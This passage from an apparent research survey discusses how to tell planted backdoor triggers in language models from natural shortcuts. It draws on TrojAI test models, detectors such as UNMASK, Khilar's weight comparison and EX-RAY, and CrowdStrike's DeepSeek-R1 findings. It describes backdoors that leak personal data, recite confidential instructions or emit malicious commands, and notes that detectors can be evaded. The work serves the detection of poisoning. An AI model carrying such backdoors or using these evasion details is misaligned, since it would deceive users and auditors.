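| Strong arbitrary trigger | 50 | 99 | 34% |
| Strong meaningful trigger | 50 | 2,970 | 1.7% |

The arbitrary trigger has a likelihood ratio of 50, so finding it raises the probability of planting from 1% to about 34%. The meaningful trigger has a ratio of less than 2, so finding it hardly changes the probability. Even with the arbitrary trigger, planting is still less likely than not, because the starting probability was so low. In a TrojAI test set, where about half the models were poisoned, finding the arbitrary trigger would raise the probability to 98%.

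The result depends most on the 0.01 chance of finding a strong arbitrary trigger in a model that nobody poisoned. If that chance were 0.001, the probability of planting would be about 83%, and if it were 0.05, about 9%. None of the studies of natural triggers described so far sorted its triggers by meaning and reported this rate. Someone would have to measure it on many clean models, finding triggers by the same method as in the real investigation.

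Test models also don't show how often real attackers choose arbitrary triggers, because the people who build these models use such triggers for reasons an attacker may not share. If only 5% of investigations of poisoned models found an arbitrary trigger, the ratio in the example would fall from 50 to 5, and the probability of planting would be just under 5%.

Calling a trigger unrelated to the behaviour also takes some judgement. TrojAI's trigger for condescending answers, "thick", looks arbitrary unless one remembers that it is British slang for "stupid". Someone who already knows the behaviour can often think of a connection like this, and someone who suspects an attack may overlook one.

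### Odd strings from a search

The main caution is that an arbitrary trigger is weaker evidence of planting if someone found it by optimisation. A search that selects strings only for their effect will usually return something odd, whether or not the model is poisoned, because very few of the trillions of possible strings are sensible phrases. One of the clean code models that Chen and colleagues studied had the trigger "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice", which looks at least as arbitrary as many planted triggers.

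In the invented example, suppose such a search returns a strong, odd-looking string for 40% of the models without a planted backdoor. That would be 3,960 of the 9,900, compared with 50 of the 100 poisoned models. A model with such a string would then have about a 1.2% chance of being poisoned, up from 1% before the search. The problem persists even when a model is known to be poisoned. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, the winning strings had little in common with the planted triggers.

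An optimiser that doesn't favour grammatical text is unlikely to return a readable phrase by chance, so a readable but irrelevant trigger such as "ILoveAppleJuice" is better evidence of planting than gibberish. The evidence is weaker when the search favours fluent text, as some do.

The argument from meaning applies most directly to triggers that came to light in some other way. A user may notice that a phrase changes a chatbot's answers, or an auditor may see an odd phrase recurring in the training data. Khilar's method also avoids searching for effective strings. It compares the weights of a suspect model with those of a trusted reference and computes, for every token in the vocabulary, how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on it. Call this value σ. Ordinary training affects some tokens more than others, so Khilar compares σ with its values for pairs of clean models:

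z = (σ − average σ for clean pairs) / standard deviation of σ for clean pairs.

The method returns the token with the highest z, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments. For the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 candidates. Across two types of model, it identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, whose triggers were invented after Khilar had fixed the statistic.

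An arbitrary word at the top of the list is better evidence of planting than an arbitrary word from an optimiser, because the method never selects a string for its effect on the output. It still doesn't prove intent, because a natural shortcut in the data used for the final training stage might leave a similar mark, and Khilar did not test one. The method also needs several clean models with the same origin as the suspect, and the main tests used models with fewer than 500 million parameters. An attacker who knew the formula could defeat it. When Khilar added a penalty on σ to the training of two poisoned designs, the method no longer ranked a piece of the trigger first, while the ASR stayed at 1.00.

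### How TrojAI chose its text triggers

A researcher who plants a trigger in a test model needs to be sure that the planted data causes the behaviour, rather than something the model learned elsewhere. An arbitrary trigger makes this easier. If "mercury laboratory thermometer" has no effect on a clean model and nearly always works on the poisoned one, the poisoning accounts for almost the whole effect. With "Spielberg" as the trigger, some of the effect might come from unaltered film reviews in the training data.

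TrojAI's testers used single words and short phrases that they could insert into a text. Some were word combinations with no real meaning, and others were idioms and common phrases. According to Reese and colleagues, the random combinations set off the behaviour more precisely but were easier for a reader to notice, while the common phrases blended in but could set off the behaviour by accident when people used them.

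An invented example shows how large the second problem could be. If a chatbot answers a million prompts a day and the trigger is an idiom that occurs once in 10,000 prompts, the target behaviour would appear about 100 times a day without the attacker, and users would probably notice. A nonsense phrase that occurs once in a billion prompts would set it off by accident about once in three years. An attacker who expects people to inspect the inputs might still prefer the idiom, but a test builder who wants a clear link between cause and effect has good reason to prefer nonsense.

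#### The phrase that completed itself

The testers wrote the first triggers by hand and paired each with a fixed response. In the April 2024 round for large language models, this made the triggers easy to detect. Given "mercury", a model would continue with "laboratory thermometer", because the full phrase had appeared many times during poisoning and seldom in earlier training. Models would also complete the fixed responses from their opening words, and the detector BAIT relies on this side effect.

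An arbitrary phrase makes this leak easier to spot. Any English language model will confidently complete a familiar idiom, so that isn't a sign of poisoning. But few ordinary texts would lead a model to expect "laboratory" immediately after "mercury", so a model that does expect it has probably seen that exact sequence many times. The trigger is arbitrary because its words have nothing to do with the behaviour it sets off. They are still related to each other, since a mercury thermometer is laboratory equipment.

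As with BAIT, a confident completion is evidence only of repetition, so an investigator would still have to test whether the phrase changes the model's behavior.

#### Changing the answer instead of the trigger

The testers responded by changing the target behaviour. They used an open Llama model to create a set of questions with two answers each, one normal and one altered in a consistent way. Training on this set taught the poisoned model to give the altered kind of answer when the trigger was present. One result was the chatbot whose answers turned into advertisements. It produced advertisements that were not in the training data, so it had learned a type of behaviour and not just a set of sentences.

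The trigger itself was still a fixed word or phrase. Reese and colleagues call this a semantic trigger modification, which could be misleading, because only the output was now defined by its meaning. Other papers use "semantic" to describe the trigger. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* uses "semantically-triggered" for attacks that respond to a topic, however the user words it. In *Trojans in Large Language Models of Code*, Hussain, Rabin and colleagues (2024) use "semantic trigger" for a change to a program that leaves its function intact, such as renaming a variable. A semantic trigger in this sense can be completely arbitrary, and the name "testo_init", which Chen and colleagues planted in code models, would qualify.

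TrojAI's text triggers covered only some of those an attacker could use. The testers did not try triggers that depend on the style of a whole text, although some of their image triggers changed the colour of a whole picture. A detector that scores well on fixed phrases may still miss a trigger based on topic or style.

### Controls for test models

Even when a trigger is arbitrary, a model can behave differently with and without it for several reasons. Each of the following controls rules out one of them.

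| Control | Example | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Matched clean model | The same training without the poisoned examples | The phrase would have had the effect anyway |
| Frequency-matched false trigger | "talkative" for "playfully" | Any equally rare word would have the effect |
| Partial trigger | "thermometer" for the whole three-word phrase | One part of the phrase is enough |
| Same trigger, different behaviour | One phrase that leads to advertisements in one model and insults in another | The phrase naturally pulls models towards that behaviour |

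#### Clean models that really match

A trigger can affect a model that was never trained on it. He et al. found that nonsense tokens flipped 32.6% of the relevant labels in a clean classifier of offensive posts. If the same tokens flipped 95% in a poisoned model, the poisoning would account for only about 62 of those percentage points.

The models being compared must match in training settings as well as data. Khilar also used the weight comparison to detect whether a model was poisoned at all. It wrongly flagged two of the six clean models in that test because they had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, the setting that controls how much each update changes the weights. Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both false positives and still flagged every poisoned model. Clean models also share a great deal that has nothing to do with poisoning. Before Khilar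 subtracted the clean average, the token scores for two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78.

A matched model can also show that a planting attempt failed. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested the Apertus family of models. Its builders had put 50 poisoned conversations into the training data, twice each, to make the models answer in German. The released models didn't respond reliably to the trigger, possibly because the examples were so few. Even builders who know what went into the data have to measure whether the trigger works.

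#### False triggers and partial triggers

A *false trigger* is a control word or phrase that resembles the real trigger but has no planted behaviour. In testing, it can show whether a measurement responds to the real trigger or to rare words in general. In training, it can teach the model to produce the planted behaviour only for the real trigger. TrojAI's testers used this training method with images. They added a trigger patch to some pictures but kept the correct labels, so that the patch alone was not enough to change the output.

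Khilar trained the language models with false triggers alongside the real one, "Quartz ledger:". The false triggers were "Quartz tally:", "Quartz complete:", "Basalt ledger:", "Safety ledger:" and "Note:", all followed by honest answers. In the designs with published proportions, the real trigger and each of the five false ones appeared in 12.5% of the training prompts, and the remaining 25% had no prefix. Detecting that a prefix was unusual would not be enough to identify the real trigger.

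Balancing how often each prefix appears matters because frequency alone can make a harmless phrase stand out. In some pilot models the real trigger was also the most frequent prefix, and comparisons between honest models ranked pieces of it as high as 4th in the whole vocabulary, even though the phrase was harmless in those models. False triggers also exposed mistakes later. With one choice of clean reference model, the method named "record" and "signal", both from false triggers, for two of six poisoned models.

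An investigator can use a *partial trigger* to test whether the model needs the whole phrase. If "thermometer" alone works nearly as well as "mercury laboratory thermometer", the real trigger is the single word, and the investigator should judge the meaning and rarity of that word instead. A full test would also include pairs of words, since a model might respond to "laboratory thermometer".

Hussain and colleagues define a partial trigger differently, by its effect when used in training. An attacker replaces the full trigger T with a fragment T′ in some of the poisoned examples. T′ counts as a partial trigger if the resulting model responds to T about as often as a model whose poisoned examples all contain T. They base the idea on earlier evidence that code models perform almost as well when random statements are deleted from their input, but they don't test it by poisoning a model. If this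 works, an attacker could make a planted phrase harder to find in the data. Training on fragments might also teach the model to respond to them, so such responses would not show that the trigger is natural.

#### The same phrase for different purposes

If a builder can make the same phrase trigger advertisements in one model and insults in another, the phrase itself doesn't explain either behaviour. TrojAI's testers chose the trigger phrase and the target phrase separately in the April 2024 round, which makes such comparisons possible.

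Gaperon is a family of English and French language models whose builders planted harmless triggers that make the models continue an English text in another language. Antoun and colleagues studied "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", which leads to French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum", which leads to German. The first is less arbitrary than it looks, because French descends from Latin, and Latin-sounding words might make a bilingual model somewhat more likely to switch to French without any poisoning. But a general effect of Latin-sounding words could not explain both triggers, since the second sounds just as Latin and leads to German, which made up less than 1% of the training data.

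### "Playfully" and "talkative"

Two TrojAI studies used false triggers to test whether researchers can see the effect of a planted trigger inside a model. The first examined two question-answering versions of RoBERTa, a small language model. One was clean, and the other gave the answer "playfully" whenever that word appeared in the passage it was supposed to consult.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a model's internal state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable idea. They trained one autoencoder with 16,384 features for each of the 12 layers, and some features did respond to ideas such as quantity or music. If a feature represented the backdoor, "playfully" should activate it only in the poisoned model.

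To test this, they collected three sets of Wikipedia passages: passages with "playfully", passages with "talkative", and a random sample. They had chosen "talkative" because it occurs about as often as "playfully". Passages with "playfully" may differ from others in subject, so the researchers recorded features only at words for certain neutral topics, such as years, US cities and school subjects. They then compared the sets of active features using intersection over union,

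IoU(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. A backdoor feature should lower the IoU between passages with and without "playfully" in the poisoned model, compared with the clean one. It should not do so for "talkative".

In several layers, the IoU was lower in the poisoned model. But it was also lower in comparisons of only harmless passages, so the two models differed in ways unrelated to the trigger. The researchers concluded that they had no evidence of a backdoor feature. Without these control comparisons, they could easily have mistaken the lower IoU for evidence of one.

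The test may have been too insensitive to find a feature added by the trigger. If two sets share 5,000 active features and the trigger adds one more, the IoU falls only from 1 to 0.9998. The comparison would also miss any feature that is active at the word "playfully" but not at a nearby year or city. With only one poisoned and one clean model, the researchers could not tell how much two clean models would differ by chance.

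#### A later study that found trigger features

Antoun and colleagues had much more success with sparse autoencoders on Gaperon. They compared English prompts ending in a trigger, ordinary translation requests, and random text from the models' training mixture. The translation requests serve a similar purpose to a false trigger, but they match the behaviour instead of the phrase. A feature that responds to both the trigger and a translation request may simply represent French.

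Features were ranked by F1, which combines the share of a feature's activations that occur on triggered prompts with the share of triggered prompts that activate it. A perfect detector scores 1. In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best feature for the French trigger scored 0.95 when triggered examples made up about 0.02% of the autoencoder's training data, and 1.00 when they made up about 1%.

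Several differences from the TrojAI study could explain this. Antoun and colleagues looked at the last token of the trigger itself, where earlier research had located the signal, and they scored features one by one instead of comparing whole sets. They also included the trigger in the autoencoder's training data, which an investigator who doesn't know the trigger couldn't do.

A feature that detects a trigger may have no effect on the behaviour. Antoun and colleagues tested this by switching features off in triggered prompts and adding them to ordinary ones. Many features from the attention and feed-forward parts of the network were good detectors, but changing them had little effect. Changing features of the residual stream, the running state that each layer reads and updates, had more effect. Adding the best one to ordinary English prompts made 95% of the continuations French. For German,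 the best feature at the same layer had an F1 of about 0.95, but adding features produced German in only 7% of continuations.

The comparison did not include a harmless Latin-sounding phrase, so some of the detectors might respond to such phrases in general. This doubt applies less to the features that switched the language when added to an ordinary prompt, because that prompt contained no Latin.

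*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that, in the middle layers, the signal from Gaperon's French trigger travelled in a direction at right angles to the one that normally represents French. A request for French in plain words might use the normal direction. If natural triggers also did so, the signal's direction could help distinguish them from arbitrary planted ones.

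### A probe that recognised the last word

The second TrojAI study used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. The researchers took 40 of the 209 language models that the testers had trained for the April 2024 round, including some with triggers too weak for the official test, and trained probes for every trigger in each model. The procedure was:

1. Insert the trigger at a random point in a question and delete everything after it.
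2. Prepare clean questions by cutting them off at a random point.
3. Record the model's internal state h at the last token, after each layer.
4. Average the states for inputs that set off the behaviour, giving μ₁, and the states for all other inputs, giving μ₀.
5. Score new inputs by the dot product (μ₁ − μ₀) · h, where a high score means that the input resembles those that set off the behaviour.

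An input counted as setting off the behaviour if it contained the trigger and the target text appeared within the next 50 tokens.

A probe could score well just by recognising the trigger's last word, because every triggered input ends with that word and the clean inputs end with all sorts of words. The researchers therefore made a second set of clean inputs that ended with the trigger's last word but not the rest of the trigger.

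The best probes did equally well with both sets. With the best layer chosen for each trigger, the mean AUC was 0.935 and the median 0.993. But at the model's input, before any layer had processed the text, probes trained without the false trigger performed well by relying entirely on the last word, while those trained with it did no better than guessing. After about four of the 32 layers, both kinds performed well, which means that the model had by then combined the last word with the words before it.

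Almost all the probes stopped improving after the fourth layer. The researchers suggest that most of the learned behaviour appears there. But the probes show only that information about the trigger is available by that point, and the model may turn it into behaviour elsewhere. Each layer passes its state on to the next, so a probe on a later layer can still detect a signal that an early layer added. Khilar found a similar gap between detecting a trigger and controlling it. The trigger still worked 97% of the time after Khilar restored all the weights that the method had examined to their original values.

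#### What the probes were reading

The position of the target text in training made the largest difference. The mean AUC at the best layer was 0.998 when the testers had trained the model to produce the text immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when they had placed it at a random position after the trigger.

The researchers measured the model's state at the end of the trigger. In the first group, the model was about to produce the target text at that point, so the probes may have detected the coming output rather than the trigger. One way to check would be to include prompts that lead to the same text for a legitimate reason, as Antoun and colleagues did with requests for translation. In the second group, the target text might also have appeared after the 50-token limit. The researchers would then have counted the input as not setting off the behaviour, which could have lowered the AUC.

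Across all triggers, including the false one, the correlation between strength (ASR) and ease of detection (AUC) was 0.82. Strength by itself explained much less than this, because triggers followed immediately by their target text tended to be both stronger and easier to detect. The correlation was 0.48 within that group and −0.20 among the other triggers.

Neither the attention experiments nor the two TrojAI studies included a natural trigger. A probe might respond just as clearly to a phrase that a model had learned to rely on from clean data.

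## Planted triggers that look natural, and natural triggers that look planted

To avoid suspicion, an attacker can choose a trigger that belongs in ordinary text. Some triggers that nobody planted also look as odd as anything an attacker would invent. Both kinds weaken the argument from meaning, but the planted ones weaken it less than one might expect, because a trigger can fit its surroundings and still have nothing to do with the behaviour it sets off.

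### Triggers that fit the text

Researchers were already building such triggers in 2020. In *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) poisoned BERT and two other models of the time to respond to combinations of ordinary words inside a sentence on the same subject as the surrounding text. In one example, a passage about eye damage after a solar eclipse contains an extra sentence with the words "frozen" and "forest", and the model continues with abusive text. Simple checks could find trigger words scattered at random through a text but seemed ineffective against these sentences. The sentences weren't perfect, though, and the one in the eclipse passage describes frozen light falling over a forest.

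Neither "frozen" nor "forest" has anything to do with abuse, so the argument from meaning still works once an investigator has isolated the two words. Isolating them is hard because the sentence looks relevant and neither word is the whole trigger.

Ordinary topic words can also be planted triggers. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes backdoored assistants that send a user's stored personal details to an attacker when a question contains common words from the assistant's field, such as "caregiver" and "support". These triggers are meaningful because they relate to the topic of the conversation, which explains why they appear in a question but not why the assistant gives away the user's details. Honest training data is unlikely to teach an assistant to do that, so the leak is a reason to suspect a backdoor even when the trigger words look natural.

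To hide a backdoor completely, an attacker would also need a trigger related to the behaviour. For example, someone might plant "masterpiece" as a trigger for "positive" in a film-review classifier. An investigator who found it would probably attribute it to ordinary reviews in the training data. But the word already pushes a clean classifier towards "positive", so the backdoor would only help the attacker with reviews that the natural association fails to flip.

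### "Please", "given" and "function"

In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether common words make poor triggers, since ordinary users would set off the backdoor all the time. They used LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. Such models start with a blank answer and fill in the words over several rounds, in any order, instead of left to right. The planted backdoor made LLaDA answer coding requests with a malicious command.

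| Trigger | Clean coding instructions that contain the word | ASR | Target behaviour without the trigger | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sudo | 0.0% | 100% | 0% | 1.000 |
| please | 0.1% | 89% | 0% | 0.998 |
| given | 23% | 92% | 0% | 1.000 |
| function | 15% | 87% | 0% | 0.994 |

The backdoor still worked with all three common words, though its attack success rate was slightly lower. UNMASK, the detector Wang and colleagues developed, flagged all 100 triggered requests for each word, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean requests.

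The zeros in the fourth column are surprising. If "given" set off the behaviour wherever it appeared, and the test requests resembled the training instructions, about 23 of the 100 clean requests should have produced the malicious command. In the triggered requests, the word came before an otherwise complete instruction. The model had probably learned to respond to "given" in that odd position, where it appears much less often than it does elsewhere.

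That odd placement also helps the detector. UNMASK gives each word in a request a score as follows:

1. Hide the word and measure how much the model's predictions for the answer change. Call this the influence, I.
2. Record the probability c that the model assigns to the hidden word, given the rest of the request.
3. Record the probability m that it assigns to the same word with the whole request hidden.
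4. Multiply I by m/(m + c).

A request counts as suspicious if its highest score exceeds a threshold set on clean requests. Suppose m is 0.01 for "given". In a sentence where the word fits, c might be 0.3, which would make the multiplier 0.03. If the word is placed in front of a complete instruction, c might be 0.0001, which would make the multiplier 0.99.

The multiplier measures whether a word fits its context, not whether its meaning is related to the behaviour. A word in a well-written trigger sentence could therefore get a low score even if its meaning had nothing to do with the output. Trigger phrases show a mild version of this problem, because the detector hides one word at a time and the remaining words can make the hidden one predictable. With "beautiful butterfly gone" as the trigger, UNMASK caught 93% to 100% of triggered requests for three target behaviours, but only 61% for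 a fourth.

Wang and colleagues did not test whole trigger sentences or natural shortcuts. They compared UNMASK with seven older detectors, but not on the three common words. On the 40 poisoned models in the main experiments, UNMASK detected 99.3% of triggered requests on average, and the best older detector detected 54.8%.

### The length of the input

A trigger doesn't have to contain particular words. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained models to misbehave when an input reached a certain length, whatever it was about. Language models have to track the position of each token to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", so they also have information about length.

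In the main test, the models classified news articles. The attack success rate was above 96% in all four models, whether the trigger was an exact length, a range of lengths or any length above a threshold. With an exact length, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-3 on other inputs fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%. A clean model gave the target label to about 25% of the test articles, so the poisoning accounts for the label on only roughly three quarters of them.

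A search over words can't identify a trigger such as "more than 90 tokens". At best, it might return a long string whose words don't matter, and an investigator could waste a lot of time trying to interpret them. According to Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see*, the three defences the researchers tried either failed or caught the attack by accident.

Wen and colleagues also tested what the model was responding to by taking texts of 30 to 60 tokens, well below the 90-token threshold, and changing only the position numbers the model received. Adding the same amount to every position had no effect, and the model gave the target label 24.2% of the time. Doubling the positions, so that the tokens seemed twice as far apart, raised this to 81.7%, and tripling them raised it to 100%. The trigger was therefore the apparent distance between tokens, which normally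 grows with length.

Length can also be a natural shortcut. In their 2018 study of SNLI, Gururangan and colleagues found that the second sentence tended to be longer in neutral pairs and shorter in entailments. A classifier that favours one label for long inputs could easily have learned to do so from unpoisoned data. The planted length triggers lacked the sharp threshold that would have made them look more deliberate. Inputs just short of the trigger length sometimes set off the behaviour too, perhaps because the model represents neighbouring positions similarly.

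The behaviour is again more informative than the trigger. In another experiment by Wen and colleagues, long inputs made a chatbot reveal its confidential instructions word for word. Long conversations can make an ordinary chatbot forgetful or inconsistent, but it is hard to see why untampered data would teach it to recite its instructions once the input passes a certain length.

### Planted triggers that seldom work

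A low success rate can also make a planted trigger look natural. Reese and colleagues point out that an attacker may not need a reliable trigger if the model will see it many times. A trigger that works 20% of the time has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts. Such a trigger may also take fewer poisoned examples to plant.

TrojAI's testers also checked their detectors on question-answering models with weakly planted triggers. They measured a trigger's success by F1, which here reflects how closely the model's answers matched the planted ones. Most of these models scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6, whereas the official round had required at least 0.75.

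Some of the weakest planted triggers that Reese and colleagues list come from a 2024 competition for image classifiers, whose organisers planted 16 triggers in one model. Eight were patches or visual styles, with attack success rates (ASR) of 82% to 100%. The other eight were everyday objects, with ASRs from 17.6% for a chair to 42.8% for a doughnut. A fork led to the label "cicada" 30.8% of the time. The natural trigger "tomatoes" worked on 90% of reviews, almost three times the rate of the planted fork.

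Meaning is a more useful clue than strength for the fork, because a model is unlikely to learn a link between forks and cicadas from ordinary photographs. Meaning is less useful for another trigger in the same model, an apple that led to the label "bucket" 38.7% of the time. People put apples in buckets, so someone who didn't know the organisers had planted this link could reasonably take it for an accident.

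### Triggers that never appeared in the data

Inspecting the training data may not reveal a planted trigger. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., 2025) describes *inductive backdoors*, in which a model infers the trigger from other examples.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model on benevolent goals that matched those of the reformed killer robot in the film *Terminator 2*. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the murderous goals of the robot in the first film, which is set in that year. The training examples had contained neither the year nor the murderous goals, but the model knew the films from its earlier training and extended the pattern to the first film.

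Counting words can't detect such a trigger. The z-score of Gardner and colleagues, for example, needs texts that contain the word, and there are none. The examples don't look suspicious individually either, since they all show good behaviour.

Whether "1984" seems arbitrary depends on what the investigator knows. A year that turns a helpful model murderous looks like a code that an attacker chose, unless the investigator knows the films and recognises the character. Recognising the character doesn't show whether the trigger was planted, because an attacker could choose the examples to produce this effect, and a company that wanted a chatbot with a friendly film character's personality might produce it by accident.

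### Odd strings that nobody planted

The argument from meaning also fails when an arbitrary trigger arises without an attacker. *Glitch tokens* are the clearest example. Before training a language model, its developers build a vocabulary of tokens from a collection of text. A string that is common in that collection gets its own token, even if it almost never appears in the text used to train the model. The numbers that represent such a rare token inside the model stay close to their random starting values.

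Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp*, reported many such tokens in OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. The best known, the one in their title, was a Reddit user's name. When they asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat it, the model answered "distribute". Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found under-trained tokens in many other models.

Like the triggers that attackers favour, a glitch token can be rare, unrelated to the behaviour it sets off and dependent on an exact string. But it misfires because it hardly appeared in the training data, whereas a planted trigger works because training repeatedly paired it with one output. A glitch token's effects also tend to be erratic, such as evasions, misspellings or unrelated words, so they would look less like sabotage than an advertisement that a chatbot reliably inserts.

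Glitch tokens make it more likely that an auditor will find an arbitrary trigger in a clean model. If 0.1% of a 50,000-token vocabulary were badly under-trained, an auditor who tried every token would find 50 strings that might make the model behave strangely. Finding one of these would be weak evidence of a planted backdoor, as with odd strings from an optimiser.

Universal adversarial suffixes are another example. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou and colleagues (2023) searched for strings that would make a chatbot comply with a harmful request when added to it. They found strings of unrelated words and punctuation that worked for many requests. These strings have much the same effect as the triggers that the SaTML competition's organisers planted, and look at least as strange.

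Zou and colleagues ran the search on open models. The suffixes also worked on commercial chatbots from several companies, though much less often on some than on others. One attacker is very unlikely to have planted the same string in all of them. A suffix that works on only one model is harder to interpret, because it might be a planted trigger or might exploit a weakness that other models don't share.

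### DeepSeek-R1 and the word "Tibet"

In most of these examples, researchers knew whether someone had planted the trigger. No one outside DeepSeek can be sure whether anyone planted the triggers that the US security company CrowdStrike reported in DeepSeek-R1. The Chinese company released this 671-billion-parameter model in January 2025, and OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) recorded CrowdStrike's claim that September. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reported nearly twice as many flaws in code for the Islamic State and noted that DeepSeek had not yet responded.

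#### What CrowdStrike did

CrowdStrike published the details in November in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and told the model in its instructions whom the code was for. They combined descriptions such as "for an industrial control system" with others such as "based in Tibet" or "run by the Falun Gong", a religious movement banned in China. They tested 121 combinations and ran each task five times, for 250 answers per combination and 30,250 in total. They used the open model directly, so no filter in DeepSeek's app could have affected the results.

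Another language model graded the security of each answer from 1 to 5. On 85 answers that a person had also graded, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. The 9% error rate is about as large as the effect CrowdStrike reported, but it could explain the effect only if errors were more common for some combinations than for others. That could happen if the generated code mentioned Tibet and the mention influenced the grader.

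Without any added description, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. Lawfare reports 16% for a Western open model. R1's rate rose to 27.2% when it was writing for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline.

If both figures come from 250 answers, the test that Reese and colleagues used to compare error rates gives a score of about 2.2. About two of 120 harmless combinations would show a rise at least this large by chance. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several descriptions, including those that mentioned Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet, but doesn't name the test or explain how it accounted for the number of comparisons. Combining all the answers that mentioned Tibet would give stronger evidence than any single combination.

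The effect on R1's refusals was much larger. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. It often wrote a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning, then refused in one line.

#### Intent and replication

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its models specifically to write insecure code. Chinese rules require generative AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". Training R1 to comply might have given it negative associations with certain names, which then affected its code. CrowdStrike suggests this may be a case of *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated ways.

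*R1dacted* (2025) provides independent evidence that R1 treats these subjects differently. It examined R1's censorship using 10,030 prompts and found similar behaviour in the earlier model DeepSeek-V3, at a significantly lower rate. The researchers had selected the prompts because R1 censored its answers to them, so almost any other model would have had a lower rate. The difference therefore does not necessarily mean that R1 received additional political training.

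*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a LessWrong post by gersonkroiz, describes a failed attempt to replicate the coding result. The tests covered two of the triggers and a control on 20 tasks, with five runs each. Neither a five-point grade nor yes-or-no questions about particular flaws showed a noticeable difference. gersonkroiz cautions that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its experiment and that the replicators had no background in security.

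The replication was also too small to refute the claim. If the true rates were 19% and 27.2%, a test with 100 answers in each group would detect the difference at the usual 5% significance level only about 28% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 410 answers in each group, assuming the answers are independent.

#### Does it look planted?

The four properties that can make a trigger look suspicious give a mixed picture here.

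| Property | In DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|
| Meaning unrelated to the behaviour | Yes, at first sight. Tibet has no bearing on how to write secure code |
| Rare | Unusual in coding requests, but common in news and history |
| Close variants fail | Unknown for near-synonyms, but several names on related political subjects had an effect |
| Works nearly every time | No. At 27.2%, vulnerable code was only 8.2 points more common than without the trigger |

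Only the first property clearly applies, and even that depends on how much the investigator knows. "Tibet" and "insecure code" look unrelated until the investigator learns that R1 also refuses requests on politically sensitive subjects. The pattern then looks more like a reaction to a topic than to a code word.

An effect this small and spread out, if it is real, is what one would expect from a side effect of political training. Sabotage is still possible, because planted triggers can be weak and an attacker who wanted deniability might prefer a small effect. If it is a side effect, neither "planted backdoor" nor "natural shortcut" describes it well, because DeepSeek would have deliberately trained R1 to avoid certain subjects and accidentally made its code less secure. The company could test this by training a copy of R1 without the political material and giving it the same tasks, but outsiders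 don't have the data to do that.

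## Tests to run on a trigger once it is found

A trigger's meaning, rarity and strength may not be enough to determine where it came from, as "Tibet" in DeepSeek-R1 shows. Someone with the model's weights can also examine how the trigger produces its effect and what traces it left, and someone with the training data can look for the cause directly.

Researchers developed most of these tests to tell poisoned models from clean ones, which is easier than telling a planted trigger from a natural one of the same strength. Of the methods below, only EX-RAY has figures for the harder problem.

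### Features that separate two classes

Liu and colleagues built EX-RAY to filter out the false alarms that scanners such as ABS raised on clean image classifiers. A natural trigger tends to add features that already distinguish the target class, as a junco's beak does when pasted onto a hummingbird. A planted trigger usually works through other features.

The test needs the weights, the trigger, and a few clean samples of the victim class V (the class whose label the trigger changes) and the target class T. Let a_V and a_T be the values of the neurons in one inner layer for a sample of each class, and let h be the rest of the network. EX-RAY searches for a mask M, which gives each neuron a number from 0 to 1, such that

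h(M·a_T + (1 − M)·a_V) = T and h(M·a_V + (1 − M)·a_T) = V,

with the sum of M as small as possible. Exchanging the masked neurons' values between the two samples then also exchanges their labels. The test has five steps:

1. Find the mask M₁ that separates clean samples of V from clean samples of T.
2. Find the mask M₂ that separates clean samples of V from the same samples with the trigger.
3. Take the smaller of the two masks' values for each neuron, add these up, and divide by the sum of the smaller mask.
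4. Call the trigger natural if the result is above a threshold β.
5. Otherwise, try each mask on the other pair of samples, and call the trigger natural if the labels still switch more than 80% of the time.

If the masks add up to 10 and 8 and their overlap is 6, the result of step 3 is 0.75.

The exchange has to work in both directions because a trigger can change a label by hiding features of V as well as by adding features of T. In one clean model, the trigger was natural and resembled the symbol on the target sign, but masks that worked in only one direction had just one entry in common.

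Liu and colleagues applied EX-RAY to the triggers that ABS found in three TrojAI rounds. The planted triggers were polygons on the sign or colour filters over the whole picture.

| Round and trigger | Clean models flagged by ABS | Still flagged after EX-RAY | Poisoned models flagged by ABS | Still flagged after EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, polygon | 218 of 552 | 19 | 254 of 276 | 198 |
| 2, filter | 293 of 552 | 32 | 260 of 276 | 204 |
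| 3, polygon | 208 of 504 | 46 | 235 of 252 | 200 |
| 3, filter | 334 of 504 | 39 | 213 of 252 | 149 |
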